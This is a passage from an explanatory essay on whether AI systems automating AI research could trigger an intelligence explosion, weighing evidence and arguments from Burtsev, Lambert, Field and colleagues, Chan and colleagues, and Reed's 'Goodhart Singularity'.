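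The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the return has been rising. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their best guess is that the feedback from AI into AI research was still too weak by mid-2026 for an intelligence explosion, but this estimate is preliminary and the strength of the feedback may be changing.

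We can't tell directly from the pace of progress whether AI has crossed the threshold. Burtsev shows that AI can improve quickly without amplifying itself, for instance because companies spend more on computing, and that self-amplification can begin too weakly for anyone to notice. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is therefore compatible with AI having crossed the threshold or not.

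Burtsev also shows why figures from a single company could mislead. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there, so the effects would fade if the company worked alone. If each improvement also leads to 0.4 of an improvement at the other company, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the total is 1.1 and the effects grow. Both companies could correctly report that their own feedback was too weak for an explosion, even though the industry as a whole had passed the threshold.

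### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to train open language models, accepts that AI is improving AI but expects the process to weaken. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, though he doesn't say on what scale. He thinks AI systems are good at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at something else.

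Lambert had made a related case a year earlier, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, where he described AI research as messy and dependent on intuition about data. In his example, a small data set meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning, which he called "a lucky find". But an AI system with enough computing power to try thousands of small data sets might make more such finds than people do.

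He also doubts that companies can make good use of huge numbers of AI agents. One researcher can direct three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. He wrote that even with 10,000 remote workers in a data centre, it would be "nearly impossible to channel all of them at one problem".

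Six months later, about that many OpenAI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof. This is less awkward for Lambert than it first appears, because the agents had some help from OpenAI's staff and a computer could check the result. But the only way to check an idea for training a better model is to train the model, and ten thousand agents with an idea each would have to queue for the chips.

Lambert's argument about money is stronger. He notes that the optimisations AI systems carried out by themselves in early 2026 used less than $1 million of computing a day, and he thinks companies are unlikely to leave billions of dollars' worth entirely to AI. People will still argue about which projects get the chips. Managers could decide faster if AI kept choosing well, but they would need to see some results first, and large training runs take months.

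### What AI researchers think

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 of the interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Fifteen participants separated having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

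Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Company researchers have seen the newest systems, and one described seeing earlier objections proved wrong. They also work for firms that benefit from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Academics have different incentives. One professor said that in academia "skepticism is like a cultural thing", and a student feared that colleagues would think him a crackpot if he talked about an explosion.

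The interviews are useful for learning what arguments people make, but not for estimating how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some participants through personal contacts and used an AI system to help classify the answers. They also finished before most of the automation that companies reported in 2026. One participant thought AI might need another five doublings before it could do tasks that take a person 40 hours. A year later, Chan and colleagues wrote that the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days.

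Chan and colleagues agree with the sceptics that AI research had not reached the threshold for an explosion, that the evidence on computing is mixed, and that nobody has direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They differ mainly in what they conclude from this. They want companies to report now how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, because an explosion could outpace any government's response. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the same figures, which would also help show whether extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments.

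### What AI would get better at

Even runaway progress in AI research might not produce systems that are good at everything. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. He therefore rejects the claim, made in most versions of the intelligence explosion argument, that general superintelligence would soon follow once AI takes over AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. If an AI system designed its successors to score well on AI research, they might be excellent at AI research and little else.

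AI systems can find problems to learn from without contact with the real world. They have become very good at mathematics by practising on problems that a computer can check. But Reed's argument is plausible for running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve AI, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Progress on the narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones improved at the old rate.

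Progress in AI research would probably help other fields too, because a better training method usually lets AI learn more from the same data. It would help AI learn more from existing medical records, for example, but new treatments would still need trials.
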